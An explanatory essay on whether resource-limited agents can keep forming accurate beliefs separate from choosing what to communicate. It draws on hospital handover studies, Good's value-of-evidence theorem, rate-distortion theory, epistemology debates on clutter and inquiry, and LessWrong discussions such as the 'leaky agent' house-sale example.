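# Can agents with limited memory and attention separate forming accurate beliefs from choosing what to communicate?

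## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

An agent that shares information has to work out what is true from its evidence and decide what to tell others. Textbook theories of rationality treat these as separate tasks, with probability theory governing beliefs and decision theory governing actions. In these theories, an agent with unlimited memory and computing power can finish the first task before starting the second. The division is much less clear for people, firms and computer programs, which have limits on what they can notice, store and say. Philosophers, economists, engineers, linguists and psychologists have all worked on some version of this problem.

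Hospitals run into it at every change of shift, when a doctor going home briefs the one who takes over. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analysed a simulation of this at the University Hospitals of Geneva. Thirty doctors took over four patients, answered nurses' calls about two more, and then briefed a colleague on all six, in 12 minutes on average. Three senior doctors had agreed on the essential content of each briefing. The participants got across 52% of it, and only 37% of what they said was on the seniors' list. Supervisors did no better than residents, despite 6.5 more years of experience on average. (The list is one panel's opinion, and other experts might have drawn up a different one.)

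Ambulance crews have even less time. Bietke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, observed 107 handovers at a German children's emergency department, each lasting around a minute and a half on average. After the department introduced a standard order for the briefing, with posters and reminders, crews conveyed 22% more key information in about the same time, and physicians remembered 16% more of it 15 minutes later. So how a speaker organizes a message matters. But a count of missing items doesn't show whether the speaker never noticed a finding, forgot it, or knew it and left it out.

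In a simplified case, a doctor has one minute to describe a patient with a fever, and by then she can remember only four findings about the patient. Four is a plausible limit for short-term memory, though a doctor on a hospital shift also uses longer-lasting memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites George Miller's 1956 estimate that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work that puts it as low as four.

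Epistemic rationality means forming beliefs that are accurate given the evidence. For the doctor, this means getting the probability of an infection right. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals. Messages count as actions, so it covers how she spends her minute. She is also a bounded agent, which means her memory, attention, computation or bandwidth (how much she can transmit) is limited. Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for his proposal to replace the perfectly rational agent of economics with one that has the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of why such limits matter for belief. The ideal theory requires someone who must bet on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computing costs more than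 the prize.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, argues that people can't be required to carry out reasoning that is beyond them, just as they can't be required to lift a five-ton boulder. The doctor's limits give her a reason to diagnose first and plan the briefing afterwards, because doing one job at a time is easier than doing both at once. But they also give her a reason not to separate the two jobs, because when she speaks she will no longer have the information she discarded while diagnosing.

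### Three claims about separation

People who say that believing and telling can be separated may have any of three claims in mind.

*Separate standards* is the claim that beliefs should be judged only by their accuracy, and actions only by how well they serve the agent's goals. Philosophers who work on epistemic utility make this precise by scoring beliefs. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's credence (her degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the doctor is 70% confident of an infection and there is one, her penalty is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, regardless of what she stands to gain from being confident.

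Goals may still matter when choosing this score over another. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) starts from practical losses only. It averages the losses that a wrong credence would cause over all the decisions a person might base on that credence. Under some natural assumptions, the result is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score by which a person with coherent credences never expects other credences to do better. The Brier score is one such rule. Levinstein calls epistemic value "quasi-separable" from practical value because one can score a belief without naming a particular decision, but the shape of the score depends on the kinds of decision one expects to face.

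*Separate stages* is the claim that an agent loses nothing by forming a belief first and choosing a message second. *Separate vocabularies* is the claim that an agent can think in its own categories and translate them for others without loss.

Suppose that during her shift the doctor remembers only the four findings that best indicate the cause of the fever. Her diagnosis is as good as four findings allow. The patient is also allergic to penicillin, but she has forgotten this because it is irrelevant to the cause. It is what her colleague most needs to know. Her standards are fine, her beliefs are accurate, and nobody wants her to believe something false for her colleague's sake. The problem is that she chose what to remember before considering what to tell her colleague. If she had already been thinking about the briefing in the afternoon, she would have dropped the fourth finding and kept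 the allergy.

If the doctor has complete notes, she can diagnose first and look up the allergy later, so the stages separate. But she may think of this patient as like a man she treated last winter, who seemed well and collapsed overnight. Her colleague never met that man, and explaining the resemblance would take ten minutes. No amount of planning would have cut that to one minute, so the vocabularies fail to separate even though the stages do. Conversely, two doctors who trained together and use every term the same way can still forget the allergy without complete notes.

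The separation of standards can also fail on its own. Someone might hold that the doctor ought to be a little overconfident because confidence steadies her through the night. That person rejects separate standards but can still accept that the doctor diagnoses first and briefs second.

### The ideal reasoner and Good's theorem

There is a strong case that an agent with unlimited memory and attention can form its beliefs before choosing what to communicate, because the formula it uses to update them doesn't include its goals. Such an agent updates by conditionalization. When it learns evidence *e*, its new probability for a hypothesis *h* is its old probability for *h* given *e*, which is P(*h* and *e*) divided by P(*e*).

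Suppose 20 in 100 patients like this one have a bacterial infection. A test comes back positive for 18 of those 20 and for 8 of the 80 without an infection. After a positive result, the probability of infection is 18/26, or about 69%. After a negative result, it is 2/74, or about 3%. These figures are posteriors, the probabilities an agent assigns after taking account of its evidence.

The doctor can treat with antibiotics or wait. Suppose that leaving an infection untreated causes 10 units of harm, treating someone who has no infection causes 5, and the correct choice causes none. The entries below give expected harm per patient, split by test result. For example, treating everyone who tests positive means treating 8 uninfected people in every 100, with 5 units of harm each, or 0.4 per patient.

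| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Wait | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Better act for each result | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without the test, she should wait, which has an expected loss of 2.0. With the test, she treats after a positive result and waits after a negative one, which reduces the expected loss to 0.6.

The numbers could have been anything and the test would still not have hurt. Whatever act is best without the test remains available after each result. So the best act after a positive result is at least as good as that one, and so is the best act after a negative result. Add the two columns and the informed total is at least as good as the uninformed one. In symbols, with *U* for utility (harm with the sign reversed), *a* for acts, *s* for states and *e* for results:

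$$\sum_e \max_a \sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e \sum_s P(s,e)\,U(a,s)$$

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the result. With these losses, treating is better than waiting only when the probability is above one third. A weak test that moved the doctor's probability from 20% to either 30% or 10% would therefore have no value, because she would wait in both cases.

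I. J. Good published this theorem in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was replying to A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had reached an analogous result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage proved a version in 1954.

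An unlimited agent can therefore gather all the free evidence, update on it, and only then consider its goals. It can use the same posterior for any goal. If the antibiotic is risky for a patient, the penalty for needless treatment might rise from 5 to 30. Treating now is then better than waiting only if the posterior is above 75%. The posterior after a positive test is still 69%, so the doctor waits.

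Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalization*, proved a parallel result about accuracy. Conditionalizing maximizes expected epistemic utility, provided that the score is one by which anyone would expect their own probabilities to do best. With the Brier score, a doctor who ignores the test and stays at 20% expects a penalty of 0.16. She expects about 0.075 if she conditionalizes, and 0.10 if she overreacts by treating a positive result as certain infection and a negative one as certain health. The harms of 10 and 5 don't enter into this calculation.

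### What the theorem assumes

Good's theorem covers only free evidence. Ahmed and Salow specify in *Don't Look Now* that "free" rules out spending money or time, or giving up other opportunities. Evidence is almost never free for a bounded agent, since ten minutes spent on one patient's chart can't be spent on another's. Economists who study rational inattention examine how such agents choose what to observe.

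Good's argument also requires unlimited storage. He compares the evidence one already has to a record, and treats consulting it as one more observation, worth making so long as it takes negligible time and effort. That works if the record is complete, but a new finding may make the doctor forget an old one. Even if reading the new finding took no time, she would be worse off if it was worth nothing and made her forget the test result, which reduced harm by 1.4 units. Scientists knowingly make this sort of trade. Suppes, in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, points out that many procedures in use for estimating parameters leave out part of the data because using all of it is too unwieldy.

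In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes further conditions explicit. Looking must not change what is observed, and the agent must be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms illustrates the first condition with a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, reports that it is certainly dry because he lit it to make sure.

Other people can make the theorem fail in a similar way. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a choice between a black box and a white one, with the option of first looking out the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it and take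 the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your earlier probabilities. This calculation assumes causal decision theory, which values acts by what they bring about. Looking is free but still a mistake, because the predictor filled the boxes according to whether she expected you to look.

Speakers are in this position even when there is no predictor. A doctor's silence about a scan suggests to a colleague that it was clear if the colleague knows she has seen it, but not if she hasn't. So a doctor who looks at a bad scan and then forgets to mention it may leave a trusting colleague worse off than if she had never looked.

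Ahmed and Salow add a failure that comes from limited perception. Imagine a clock face with 60 unmarked positions, where you can judge the hand's position only to within one place either way. Before looking, you think odd and even are equally likely, so you would refuse to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the hand is on an odd position, or for the same bet on even. If you look when the hand is at 53, you can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. The same happens wherever the hand points. The example depends on a disputed premise, that you can receive evidence without knowing exactly which evidence you received. Another objection is that a glance would make you favour the middle position, in which case looking would help. Still, some real evidence is about as imprecise as this, such as a report that a patient "looked a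 bit grey".

A bounded agent that communicates must normally spend effort to gather evidence and can store only a limited amount of it. Others' reactions also matter whenever they know or guess what the agent knows.

### Bits, entropy, rate and distortion

How much a limited memory or a one-minute briefing can carry is measured in bits, the unit used in Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Three bits are enough to pick out one of eight beds, because three answers can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways.

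*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of all patients are stable, a quarter need watching, an eighth are ill and an eighth are critical. Labels of equal length would take two bits per patient. Giving common conditions shorter labels, such as 0 for stable, 10 for watching, 110 for ill and 111 for critical, lowers the average to 1.75 bits. This equals the entropy, and no error-free scheme has a lower average. The formula is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, summed over the possibilities.

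If the chance of infection is 20%, the entropy is 0.72 bits. After the test, about 0.36 bits of uncertainty remain on average. The reduction, also about 0.36 bits, is the *mutual information* between the test result and the infection.

The *rate* is the number of bits that a message or stored record may use. *Distortion* is the expected loss from acting on a compressed description instead of the full one. Suppose severity runs from 1 to 4, with each level equally likely, and the colleague sets a level of monitoring to match, with a loss equal to the square of the mismatch. At a rate of two bits, the doctor can name the level, and the distortion is zero. With one bit, her best plan is to say "lower half" or "upper half". The colleague then sets 1.5 or 3.5 and is always off by 0.5, so the loss is 0.25. With no message, the colleague sets 2.5, and the average loss is 1.25. Encoding many patients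 together can do somewhat better than encoding them one at a time. The limit is given by the *rate–distortion function*, which is the smallest mutual information between the full description and the compressed one that keeps the expected loss under a given ceiling.

Distortion depends on what the description is used for. Suppose the colleague only has to decide whether to move the patient to intensive care, which is right at level 4 and wrong otherwise, and either mistake counts as a distortion of 1. With no message, the colleague never moves anyone and is wrong a quarter of the time. If the message is "upper half", levels 3 and 4 are equally likely, so the colleague is wrong in half of those cases, which is still a quarter of all cases. The bit that was best for monitoring therefore doesn't reduce errors in this decision, whereas a bit that indicated whether the patient was at level 4 would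 have removed them all.

If the doctor still remembers the exact level when the colleague asks, she can choose either bit. This is the estimate-then-encode procedure, which computes the best estimate and then compresses it into a message, and she loses nothing by using it here. If her memory held only one bit, and she stored "upper half" that afternoon, she cannot recover the other bit.

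## Philosophical arguments about limited believers and practical reasons

According to epistemic instrumentalism, forming accurate beliefs is just one way of getting what one wants. A doctor should follow her evidence about a fever because it helps her do other things, which is also why she should charge her phone. If that is right, accuracy isn't a separate standard from usefulness. Thomas Kelly attacked the view in a 2003 paper, *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality: A Critique*, and much of the later work on instrumentalism is an attempt to answer him.

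Kelly objects that people can have evidence for things they have no interest in believing. Someone who doesn't want to go to Paris has no reason to buy the ticket, but evidence doesn't stop being a reason for belief when someone lacks a relevant goal. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses a case based on one of Kelly's. Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch the repeat tonight. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it shouts that a certain character dies. Believing this serves none of Max's goals and ruins his evening. Most philosophers would still say that he now has a reason to believe it, and instrumentalism seems unable to explain where that reason comes from.

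Mark Schroeder answers that any fact might matter later. Willoughby gives the example of Delaware's state beverage, which hardly anyone cares about until it comes up as the million-dollar question on a quiz show. Believing what the evidence shows usually takes no effort, so even a small chance that a fact will matter is reason enough to believe it. This argument works for Max, who can hold plenty in mind, but it works badly for a doctor who can hold only four findings, because a fact that might matter one day would displace one that matters tonight.

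Hilary Kornblith and Adam Leite appeal to the value of following the evidence as a general rule. Someone who believes carelessly when nothing is at stake may be unable to stop when something is at stake. Other instrumentalists look for a goal that everyone shares. Lockard, in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, distinguishes theories that appeal to epistemic ends, such as believing truths, from those that appeal to practical ends. Kelly's main reply, that people don't generally have the goal of believing the truth, applies to the epistemic theories.

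Willoughby compares accuracy to health rather than looking for a single goal. People who never think about their health still have reasons to look after it, because it helps with almost everything else they want, and he thinks the same is true of accuracy. Max, for instance, would have an awkward conversation if he refused to believe his colleague. Willoughby accepts that if Max's only desire in life were to believe that the character survived, he would have no reason to believe otherwise. On Willoughby's account, people who feel that Max would still have a reason are applying a good rule of thumb to a case too strange for it.

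This account of why people care about evidence seems plausible to me. But Willoughby agrees that the strange Max would be believing against his evidence, and denies only that this matters by itself. So he and Kelly can agree on whether a belief fits the evidence and still disagree about why anyone should want it to.

Instrumentalists also have to deal with trade-offs in which one false belief leads to many true ones. Suppose a doctor could join an excellent research group only by sincerely believing its founder's mistaken theory, and would learn a thousand truths there. If beliefs are good because they lead to true beliefs, she should apparently believe the theory. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to basing epistemic norms on the value of true belief because doing so permits trade-offs like this. Tomat (2024), in *Cilji omejene epistemske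 racionalnosti* ("The Goals of Bounded Epistemic Rationality"), notes that philosophers usually limit the goal of truth to the present moment, so truths learned later can't make up for a false belief now.

### Cluttering the mind

Limits on memory give people a reason not to believe some things that their evidence supports. Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", against the idea that people ought to believe everything that follows from their existing beliefs. For example, if it will rain, then it follows that it will rain or the moon is made of cheese. Any other claim could replace the one about the moon, so the list of such conclusions is endless. Nobody could remember them all, or benefit from doing so.

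Jane Friedman turned Harman's remark into a stricter rule in 2018. She calls a subject "junk" for a person if having beliefs about it would serve none of that person's interests, and her rule is that one must not believe junk. If the rule holds, excellent evidence isn't enough to make a belief permissible, because permissibility also depends on the believer's interests.

Tomat takes a milder position. The goal of truth is both to believe truths and to avoid falsehoods. A person could do the first by believing almost everything and the second by believing almost nothing, and neither aim is enough to determine which truths are worth the effort. Tomat concludes that limited agents can aim at knowledge and understanding as well as truth, but should restrict their inquiries to questions relevant to them.

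Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022) argue in *In Defense of Clutter* that the rule against junk shouldn't apply to beliefs at all. For example, you might have very good evidence that it will rain, and equally good evidence that your neighbour will take an umbrella to work if it does. You have no interest in your neighbour's umbrella, but while walking the dog you happen to wonder whether your neighbour will take it. The rule forbids you to answer that question, though surely you may.

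A defender of the rule against clutter could say that asking yourself a question is a way of being interested in it, but then the rule would forbid almost nothing, because you could make any belief permissible by asking about it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues suggest that if there is a rule against clutter, it governs which questions people ask and consider, and that only the evidence matters to the answer once a question has come up.

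This is the standard way of keeping goals out of belief, and it works well for the umbrella example. It is less helpful for memory. You can work out that your neighbour will take an umbrella, forget that conclusion a second later, and lose almost nothing. The doctor's problem in the handover was which findings she kept in memory, and she could have answered every question correctly and still kept the wrong four.

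### Counting windows

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, gives another argument, about attention. She imagines that she wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so she stands outside Grand Central Station for an hour and counts them. During that hour she could learn a great deal about the people going past, or work out things that follow from what she already knows, but doing either would make her lose count.

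One plausible rule is that someone who wants to answer a question ought to take the necessary means to answering it. Friedman calls this a *zetetic* norm, from the Greek for seeking. It requires the inquirer to ignore the crowd. A second plausible rule, which most epistemologists accept in some form, is that anyone with excellent evidence for a claim may believe it. This permits her to form as many beliefs about the crowd as she likes. She can obey both rules by concentrating on the windows, since she doesn't have to form every belief she is permitted to form. Friedman objects that both seem to be rules for people who want knowledge, yet one allows what the other forbids. According to Haziza's (2023) *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, Friedman would reject the permissive rule and count only norms of inquiry as truly epistemic.

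That is a big revision, and there are less drastic ways to resolve the conflict. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical. In that case the conflict is an ordinary one between two kinds of norm, as when a diet forbids a cake that the law allows. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues doubt that the counter's mistake is forming the belief. To judge that more people are leaving the station than entering it, she must first ask herself the question, look at the doors and compare the two streams. Those steps break her concentration, and the judgment itself takes almost no further effort.

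Both replies rely on the idea that an agent's goals determine which questions it investigates, while the evidence determines its answers. This idea is harder to defend when evidence takes resources to gather. In the earlier example, a doctor who saw a positive test result put the probability of infection at 69%. Suppose she can run a second test of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first one's. Another positive result would raise the probability to 95%, and a negative one would lower it to 20%. The second test's value depends on the harm done by needless treatment, which was 5 units for an ordinary antibiotic and 30 for a risky one. An untreated infection still does 10 units of harm.

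| | Ordinary antibiotic | Risky antibiotic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if she stops after one positive test | 1.5 | 6.9 |
| Expected harm if she runs the second test | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Value of the second test | 0.7 | 5.3 |

If the second test takes time that would be worth 2 units to her other patients, the doctor should skip it when the antibiotic is ordinary and run it when the antibiotic is risky. So two doctors with identical patients and the same tests available could answer the same question differently. One stops at 69%, while the other goes on to 95% or 20%. Each has the right probability for her evidence, and neither believes anything because it is useful, but their goals determined how much evidence they gathered.

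One could fairly reply that "Should I run the second test?" is also a question, so goals still only choose questions. But then goals decide where to look, how long to look and what to write down, and evidence alone governs only the final step from the data in hand to a probability. Separate standards may still be defensible. It is harder to defend the claim of separate stages, which is that nothing is lost by forming a belief before thinking about its use.

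### Good methods with bad results

Working out whether the second test was worth running also took the doctor effort, which raises the question of whether she should have done that calculation or just guessed. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the regress problem. His example is a person deciding how much to save for retirement. Before picking an amount, she could choose a method for picking it, and before that, a way of choosing methods, and so on.

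Some theorists have tried to deal with the regress mathematically by showing that the series of decision problems eventually stabilizes. This typically takes uncountably many levels, and Thorstad doubts that the result has much bearing on the problems limited people face. Each level takes more effort to think through than the one below, and the benefits soon shrink. For the same reason, a doctor can't compare every way of combining diagnosis with planning a briefing. She will mostly rely on habit or on the hospital's standard form, which someone else may have designed with the briefing in mind.

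Relying on shortcuts leads to Thorstad's other paradox, which he calls rational irrationality. Someone booking a hotel for a conference might decide to take the first room she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This is *satisficing*, or settling for the first option that is good enough, and it's a sensible way to save time. But it may lead her to reject a wonderful $100 room six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for $149. Her rational method would then have produced a choice that looks irrational. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, writing that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational".

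Most theorists of bounded rationality have instead followed Herbert Simon, who counted behaviour as rational if it came from appropriate deliberation. On that view the booking was rational. Thorstad thinks this view counts too much behaviour as rational, and he uses a well-known puzzle to show why. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

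Studies suggest that people who get this wrong often have some sense that they might be mistaken. Their decision to go with the quick answer may still be reasonable, since most quick answers are right and checking every one would take far too long. But 10 cents is a bad answer, and they reached it by bad reasoning. Thorstad's solution, which he calls level separation, is to assess the answer, the reasoning and the choice of method separately.

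The same applies to beliefs in general, so we can judge a limited agent's beliefs separately from how she uses her time and attention. A doctor may assign a probability that doesn't fit her evidence even though she managed her time as well as anyone could. But then she can't tell what to do differently just from learning that her belief is irrational. As Thorstad says in his paper on bounded rationality in epistemology, avoiding some such errors would take methods so wasteful that using them would be irrational.

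Shortcuts such as simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated rules, because a complicated rule can fit chance patterns in past data that won't recur. In those cases, even a person who cares only about accuracy has a reason to leave out some of her information.

### Rounding a tiny probability

Even after an agent has chosen a question, gathered evidence and worked out the answer, it may lack the memory to store that answer exactly. In the LessWrong post *Epistemic vs. Instrumental Rationality: Approximations*, Peter de Blanc (2009) estimates the chance that a meteorite will hit his apartment tomorrow at about 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a billion billion. He then asks whether 0 or 1/2 would be the better approximation if he had to replace this number with one of them.

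De Blanc first answers as someone who cares only about accuracy, which he measures with a logarithmic score. The penalty is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability he gave to what actually happened. With a credence of 1/2, he loses one bit whether or not the meteorite comes. With a credence of 0, he loses nothing if it doesn't come and an infinite amount if it does, so his expected penalty is infinite because there is some chance that it will.

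The extra penalty he should expect from using an approximation *q* in place of the true probability *p* is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is almost exactly 1 bit for *q* = 1/2 and infinite for *q* = 0, where the first term divides by zero. So *q* = 1/2 does better under the logarithmic score.

This has some merit. An agent who updates by conditionalization can never raise a probability from 0. If De Blanc gave a meteorite hitting his apartment a probability of 0, he would have to keep it there even after seeing the crater. In practice, he says, he would make up some other explanation for the state of his apartment and keep predicting other things perfectly well.

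De Blanc prefers a credence of 0 in a meteorite strike because he wants to get on with his life. At a credence of 1/2, he would move his belongings out tonight. One commenter made the comparison more exact with the example of a meteorite shield, which is worth buying if its price is less than the probability of a strike times the damage. Suppose the shield costs $100 and a strike would do $300,000 of damage. At a credence of 1/2, the expected damage is $150,000, so he buys the shield and wastes his money. At a credence of 0, he keeps the $100. For the purchase to make sense at the true probability, the damage would have to exceed 10²⁰ dollars, far more than all the property in the world is worth.

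The conflict in this case depends on using the logarithmic score to measure accuracy. Under the Brier score, the extra expected penalty is the squared distance between the approximation and the true probability. That is 10⁻³⁶ for 0 and about 0.25 for 1/2, so 0 is far better. Another commenter suggested the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that can't exceed one bit. It also favours 0, with a divergence of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits, compared with 0.31 bits for 1/2.

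But changing the score can't remove the conflict in general. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 1 in 1,000, the damage is again $300,000, and full insurance costs $100. The expected damage is $300, so the insurance is worth buying. Someone who rounds the probability to 1/2 buys it, while someone who rounds to 0 doesn't and is $200 worse off on average. Yet 0 still gets the better Brier score. If the insurance costs $1,000 instead, rounding to 0 is the better choice, because someone who rounds to 1/2 buys the insurance and loses $700 on average. A score that ranks the two approximations without considering the price will favor the worse one in one of these cases.

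All proper scores still rank the exact probability best, and they rank errors in the same direction alike. For the meteorite, every one of them ranks 10⁻¹⁰ above 1/2, since both are too high and 1/2 is higher. Their rankings can differ when one approximation is too low and the other too high, as 0 and 1/2 are. Which of these is worse depends on the decisions one expects to face. Levinstein derives scores from practical losses, which helps to explain the difference. The Brier score gives equal weight to every probability at which a person might switch from not acting to acting. The logarithmic score gives enormous weight to switching points very close to 0 or 1, which a person would need only if the possible loss were vast and the precaution against it trivial.

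So an agent needs to know what a number will be used for if it has to round the number, but not if it can store it exactly. One commenter went further and claimed that without a utility function, no approximation can be called better than another. This is right about the choice between 0 and 1/2, but too strong in general, because the scores often agree on which approximation is better.

How often this matters depends on how severe the rounding is. An agent that can store only 0 or 1/2 has a single bit to work with. A commenter under the post observed that about seven bits would be enough for a good approximation if they stored the number's order of magnitude. Storing 2⁻⁶⁰ (about 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁸), for example, would change hardly any real decisions. Still, people often sort risks into a few coarse groups, such as "negligible" and "worth worrying about".

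Another objection in the discussion was that the example makes sense only if de Blanc will later forget that he had just two numbers to choose from. But limited memory involves this kind of forgetting. De Blanc has the exact figure when he chooses the approximation but won't have it when he acts on it later, so he is in effect leaving a note for himself.

The logarithmic score also has a direct connection with messages, as another commenter pointed out. Suppose someone sends a report every day on whether a meteorite has struck. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average number of extra bits she uses if she designs her code around the wrong probability. A code designed for a probability of 1/2 wastes about one bit a day, and one designed for a probability of 0 cannot report a strike.

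### Thinking alone

Max, the window counter, the hotel guest and de Blanc all form beliefs for their own use, and other people appear in these examples mainly as sources of evidence or distraction. This makes the arguments simpler, but it leaves out much of what a doctor has to think about when she hands over to a colleague at the end of her shift. Since she is going home, the patient's penicillin allergy may be junk by the standard of her own interests. She can count her colleague's needs among those interests, but then she has to guess what he will want to know. Rounding is also harder, because calling a 1 in 1,000 risk "negligible" may be fine for her decisions but terrible for his.

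Some philosophers give other people a larger role. Willoughby's reasons for being accurate include wanting to deserve other people's trust and to help a group find things out. Sinan Dogramaci, whose view Thorstad discusses, thinks people call each other rational or irrational to get everyone to use the same rules for forming beliefs, so that they can rely on what others tell them. People can manage only a limited number of rules, and there may be several equally good ways to shorten the list. Jennifer Carr has objected that this would make rationality partly a matter of convention. Thorstad replies that limited agents don't need Dogramaci's theory, since they could use whatever methods best promote their own accuracy.

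Tomat gives Robin McKenna's example of how the social setting changes what a person should do with evidence. In an idealized disagreement, two equally informed people both want the truth, so each should listen and adjust. In a real one, the other person may know less or only want to win, so listening and adjusting could leave someone worse informed. Daniel Friedman, in *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s*, treats inquiry as a cooperative activity in which people have rights to help from others and to a say in where the inquiry goes. These accounts give people reasons to be reliable and cooperative, but they don't settle how a doctor with room for four findings should divide that room between her own question and her colleague's.

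## The LessWrong debate on keeping truth apart from other aims

Some people can't help revealing what they believe, so when they choose a belief they also choose what to communicate. Wei Dai (2009) gave an example in *Epistemic vs. Instrumental Rationality: Case of the Leaky Agent*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. You have to leave town, so you hire an agent to sell your house. He is honest and works hard, but he can't keep secrets. If you tell him the lowest price you would accept, buyers may learn it and offer barely more, so you would probably quote him a higher figure. Dai then supposes that the agent is your own future self, and asks whether you would make yourself believe something false, perhaps with future memory-editing technology, if you could profit from it.

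Several commenters replied that a minimum price is a decision, not a fact, so raising it isn't lying. Dai therefore added a mortgage to the example. The bank will repossess the house if you don't sell by a certain date, so any price above your debt is worth taking. The size of the debt is a fact, and being wrong about it would help you.

Suppose you owe $200,000 and there is one buyer, who values the house at between $200,000 and $300,000, with every amount equally likely. He learns what you think you owe and offers a dollar more, provided the house is worth that much to him. If you know the truth, you gain a dollar. The most profitable false belief is that you owe $250,000, because you then lose the sale half the time and gain $50,000 the other half, for an average of $25,000.

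Simply resolving to refuse less than $250,000 wouldn't work. When the only offer is $200,001, you know that accepting it beats repossession, and the buyer knows you know. Some commenters suggested a contract with a third party that would impose a large financial penalty if you sold too cheaply. If the buyer knows about the contract, you gain the same $25,000 and your beliefs stay accurate. Others would stop your beliefs from leaking to the buyer. One commenter argued that a rational future self would suspect the figure and correct it, so the memory editing would have to remove the suspicion too.

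The lie also causes social harm. A commenter who would probably tell it for a large enough profit noted that if everyone did so, the bargaining advantages would cancel out and the false beliefs would remain. Suppose you owe $200,000 and the house is worth $240,000 to the buyer. If you convince yourself that you owe $25,000 more and he convinces himself that the house is worth $25,000 less, you won't accept less than $225,000 and he won't pay more than $215,000, so you both miss a good deal. This kind of self-deception is hard to punish because it is hard to detect.

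A leaky agent lacks control over what it reveals, but it can have perfect memory, unlike Peter de Blanc's agent, which rounds tiny probabilities. We can still judge whether the leaky agent's beliefs are accurate separately from whether they are useful, since its belief about the mortgage is false however much money it earns. But the agent can't form beliefs first and then choose what to communicate unless it can find a contract or learn to keep a secret. Leaking isn't always a handicap, though. Another commenter pointed out that buyers would believe a truthful agent who told them that someone else had made a better offer.

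### Distinguishing two jobs and dividing them

Software engineers try to give different tasks to different parts of a program so that they can improve one part without breaking another, a practice they call separation of concerns. In 2019 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of artificial agents, suggested on LessWrong that people do something similar when they ask whether a claim is true without asking whether it would be useful. Demski thought people could extend the habit to other distinctions, such as between having a preference and asking others to act on it. When friends choosing a restaurant hear every preference as a demand, they become reluctant to suggest one.

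A speaker needs the listener's cooperation to make these distinctions. One commenter said it is hard to say one thing without accidentally implying another, and proposed that the speaker promise to mean only the literal words and the listener agree to take them that way.

Dai commented that only bounded agents need to separate forming beliefs from choosing what to communicate. An unlimited agent could compare every complete way of thinking and speaking and choose the one that best served its goals. It could never do worse this way than by keeping the two separate, because keeping them separate is one of the options it would compare. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which shows that such an agent can form its beliefs first but not that it needs to.

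For a limited agent, the effort of searching affects whether to choose methods separately or together. Suppose a doctor knows ten ways of diagnosing a patient and ten ways of briefing a colleague. She would have to compare 100 pairs to find the best combination, but only 20 options if she chose the best diagnostic method and then the best briefing. With five such jobs, she would have to compare 100,000 combinations or 50 separate options. The shorter search reliably finds the best combination only if the jobs don't affect each other. It would miss a diagnostic method that is slightly worse on its own but helps her remember to tell her colleague about the patient's penicillin allergy.

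Dai also asked why people should give up strategies that put little weight on truth for its own sake, since most people follow them and evolution has presumably had a very long time to refine them. Dai suggested that evolution favours what works for individuals, while a group does better if its members treat truth as a separate matter. Another commenter gave the example of a court, which determines whether someone broke the law instead of deciding directly what should happen to that person. This commenter also thought that where a society doesn't respect such divisions, an intelligent person has an incentive to become good at lying and acting in order to think freely in private. Those skills would prevent the kind of leak that occurs in Dai's house sale example.

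Demski agreed that separation of concerns isn't an argument by itself, because whether to separate two concerns depends on more than being able to distinguish them. But Demski found the separation overwhelmingly useful in practice, and Dai also strongly favoured it. They disagreed less about the conclusion than about what would justify it, and neither had measurements of how much the separation helps or hurts.

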